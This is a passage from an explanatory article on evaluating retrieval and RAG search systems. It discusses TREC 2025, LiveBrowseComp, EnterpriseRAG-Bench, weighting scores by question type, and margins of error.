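The track also compared human and automatic marking of the final answers. For each question, assessors edited a list of essential facts, and either an assessor or GPT-4.1 marked which of them each answer fully stated. The two methods ranked the systems in a similar order, but GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to all 20 submissions that people marked, by 3 to 16 points and about 9 on average. The best human-marked submission scored 39 percent with human marking and 48 percent with GPT-4.1. A developer could use automatic marking to choose between systems, but would need some human marks to know how good the chosen one is.

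TREC's 2025 questions resemble everyday use less than its passages do. The organisers replaced the previous year's short queries with requests of two or three sentences, which software wrote from groups of related queries. One covers the effect of sport on society, athletes' pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment, training and mindset. A system could do well on such requests and still fail on a one-word query such as "Timetable?".

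NIST's *2025 RAG Search Track* (2025) page offers the track's questions and judgments for anyone to use. They apply only to the track's web corpus, so a company would have to pay for judgments on its own documents.

### Asking about recent events

If a model already knows the answers, a good score is weak evidence that it can search well. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) first measured this problem on BrowseComp, an older set of difficult web-search puzzles. Without searching, six models each answered between 20.4 and 44.5 percent of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

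The new benchmark has 335 questions that people wrote from recent records of news events, films, video games, software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes. Each question needs at least one fact that was less than 90 days old when the benchmark was made. The makers avoided famous events, which models might learn about quickly, and facts that could soon change, such as box-office totals. Reviewers then searched for older pages containing the same facts and removed any question for which they found one.

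Without search, every model scored below 2 percent. The next table gives scores with search, in percent, for seven of the eleven models and for people.

| Who searched | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | −35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | −28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | −27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | −34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | −27.0 |
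| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | −23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | −13.8 |
| People | 30 | 31 | +1 |

The other four models lost 30 to 32 points. The abstract gives a range of 25 to 40 for all of them, which the paper's table doesn't support. People solved about the same share of both sets and took about as long on each, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop. Most of the models still did at least as well as the people on the new questions.

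*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer predict search ability reliably, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the drop in scores. The same three models lead both sets, and the rank correlation between the sets is 0.74, or about 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2. For these models, memory raised scores a great deal but changed the order much less.

In a related experiment, the researchers removed all the documents that supported the answers from the corpus but left misleading ones in place. Six models then found the right answer to an average of 6.2 percent of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1 percent when they had no search at all. The researchers didn't measure whether the models declined to answer the other questions or invented answers.

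Using recent pages solves the memory problem only for a while, because newer models will train on pages from early 2026. Thakur and colleagues' *Minecraft* test has the same weakness. Replacing the questions is expensive. Workers earned about $9.60 an hour, and each question entered the set only after three people had failed to solve it within 30 minutes. If they all used the full half hour, that check alone cost about $4,800 for the 335 questions. The questions are also puzzles that few users would ask, and all of them have answers.

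### Inventing a company

Public web pages are a poor substitute for a company's messages, tickets and meeting notes. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) therefore had language models write about 512,000 documents for a fictional technology company, Redwood Inference. People helped to plan the company's projects, staff and folders. For the core documents, the models were given other documents from the same project, so that the documents would refer to the same decisions and meetings. For the much larger remainder, the models were given only general information and the names of neighbouring files, which was cheaper but made the documents less connected.

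The team then made the collection messier by moving 8 percent of the documents to the wrong folders and writing near-copies with altered facts, some of which supersede the originals. In both the resulting corpus and a sample of real documents from Onyx, the company behind the benchmark, a document's ten nearest neighbours had an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for a collection of web pages. A search must therefore distinguish between many similar documents. The generated chats are less realistic, because they stay on topic far more than real ones, and Onyx's own data was the only company data in the comparison.

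Language models also wrote the 500 questions. The model started from a single document for some question types, and for others it explored the corpus or used groups of documents made for the purpose. The team then used three retrieval systems to search for relevant documents that were missing from the original labels. They discarded questions that needed correction, which improved the labels but probably also removed some of the vaguer questions.

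Twenty questions, or 4 percent, are unanswerable. The model generated each one from several related documents, targeting a detail just outside what they covered. All three of the paper's baseline systems, which used GPT-5.4 to write the answers, recognised all 20 as unanswerable. This is encouraging, especially as the questions were designed to make the systems retrieve plausible but irrelevant documents. It probably helped that the company was invented, so GPT-5.4 could not answer from its training data.

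Twenty questions is a small sample, however. A system that failed on 14 percent of such questions would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 20 right. The questions also have little effect on the total score, so a system that never refused could still score up to 96 percent.

Scores by question type are more informative than the total. BM25 answered 79.4 percent of the basic questions correctly but only 44.8 percent of those with roundabout wording. Dense retrieval scored 50.3 and 32.8 percent. The two types contain different questions about different documents, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but BM25's overall score of 68.8 percent does not show the gap.

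Corpus size matters too. Sun and colleagues found that both BM25 and dense retrieval missed more gold documents as the corpus grew from 5,000 documents to its full size, so a pilot on a small sample would overstate how well the search works. A benchmark can check for this with the method in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, which keeps a fixed core of 1,144 documents and enlarges the corpus around it by a quarter at each step.

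The results table on Onyx's *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) page ranks Onyx's own product, running on GPT-5.4, first with 72.4 percent, ahead of the next system with 68.2 percent. Onyx designed the test, ran the comparison and verifies outside entries, and its product may suit a corpus that resembles its own documents. None of this shows the result is wrong, and Onyx has released the data and code so rivals can repeat the test. Until an independent group does so, the benchmark is more useful for finding a system's weak points than for choosing a supplier.

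### Weighting the scores by expected traffic

A benchmark with several types of question needs a way to combine their scores. One method is to multiply each type's score by its expected share of traffic and add the results. Suppose a system has the following scores, where the last is the share of unanswerable questions it correctly refuses.

| Type of question | Expected share | Score | Contribution |
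|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 0.90 | 0.450 |
| Misspelt | 20% | 0.77 | 0.154 |
| Ambiguous | 10% | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Unanswerable | 20% | 0.45 | 0.090 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.744 |

The system would score 0.90 on a clean benchmark, but the developer should expect about 0.74 in use. The expected score falls by 0.045 for every ten percentage points of traffic that shift from clear to unanswerable questions, but by only 0.013 if they shift to misspelt questions instead.

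A second system that scores 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.77 on the four types has the same total, 0.744, but the two totals differ when the mix of types changes.

| Clear / misspelt / ambiguous / unanswerable | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 80 / 10 / 5 / 5 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 50 / 20 / 10 / 20 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 30 / 15 / 10 / 45 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Testers should therefore publish the four scores as well as the total. Readers can then apply their own weights, and developers can see what to fix. A system that scores low on misspelt questions may need a better retriever, while one that scores low on unanswerable questions may need new instructions or more documents.

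The weights are estimates too. If a developer finds that 20 of 100 collected questions are unanswerable, the true share could easily be anywhere from 12 to 28 percent. For the first system, that uncertainty alone moves the total by up to about 0.035 either way. Some questions also belong to two types, such as a misspelt question that has no answer, so the tester needs a rule for assigning each to one.

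### How many questions are enough?

For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In Warsaw, *p* was about 0.53 and *n* was 165, which gives a margin of 0.076, or about 8 percentage points either way. The margin shrinks slowly as the set grows.

| Questions with a marked answer | Margin at a score of 0.53 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points |
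| 50 | 14 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 165 | 8 points |
| 660 | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

If half of the 50 to 100 questions in Kucia and Gawlik's checklist had no matching page, as in Warsaw, only 25 to 50 would remain for scoring the search. That is enough to detect a 30-point drop, but far too few to choose between two retrievers whose scores differ by two points. The true margins of error are somewhat wider than the number of questions alone would suggest, because questions from the same student are not independent.

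The same arithmetic applies to leaderboards. The top four models on *LiveBrowseComp* are within 3.2 points of each other, but the margin of error for a score of 40 percent on 335 questions is about 5 points, so their order is uncertain. Onyx leads by 4.2 points on 500 questions. If the two systems had each answered a different set of 500, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points. It is probably smaller because they answered the same questions, but calculating it requires the results for each question.

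A test set doesn't need the same mix of question types as the traffic. With 100 questions of each type and the weights from the first example, the margin of error on the total score is about 4 points. The margin on the score for unanswerable questions is 10 points, so a developer who cares most about refusals should collect more unanswerable questions.

### Private logs, changing traffic and other objections

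Companies often can't publish their users' questions, and *OrgForge* (2026) notes that real datasets of this kind carry legal limits on sharing. This helps to explain why public benchmarks use other questions, but a company can still test privately on its own users' questions. Before launch, when no logs exist, it can collect questions through a survey or a pilot like the one for GOV.UK Chat. A company could also publish only the share of each type of question, which others could copy into a tool like DataMorgana. Synthetic company records are easier to share, although *WinSyn* (2026) acknowledges that existing ones often sacrifice some realism, scale or ease of checking the answers.

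The mix of questions also changes, as when students ask mostly about timetables in October and about exams in January. If each type of question is scored separately, the developer can recalculate the total for a new mix without rerunning the test. New topics require new test questions, which could come from a small monthly sample of real queries. Without an older, fixed set as well, the developer can't tell whether a score fell because the system got worse or because the questions got harder. Regenerating a test, as RefusalBench does, reduces the risk that models have memorised it, but doesn't add the topics users have started to ask about.

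The cost of labelling is a more serious difficulty. Finding one page for each question, as the two students did in Warsaw, is much cheaper than grading a hundred passages, but it leaves good passages unmarked. An LLM judge that reads the retrieved passages can fill many of these gaps. People would then need to check only a sample of both the passages it accepted and those it rejected. The nine-point difference at TREC is a good reason to do this check.

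A low score on real questions can be hard to explain because misspellings, missing details, an outdated page and a poor search may all contribute at once. Testers can separate these causes by starting with real questions and changing one thing at a time. For example, they can correct only the spelling of a user's question and run both versions, or add a missing page to the corpus and ask again. The original questions give an estimate of performance in use, and the pairs show how much of the loss each repair would recover.
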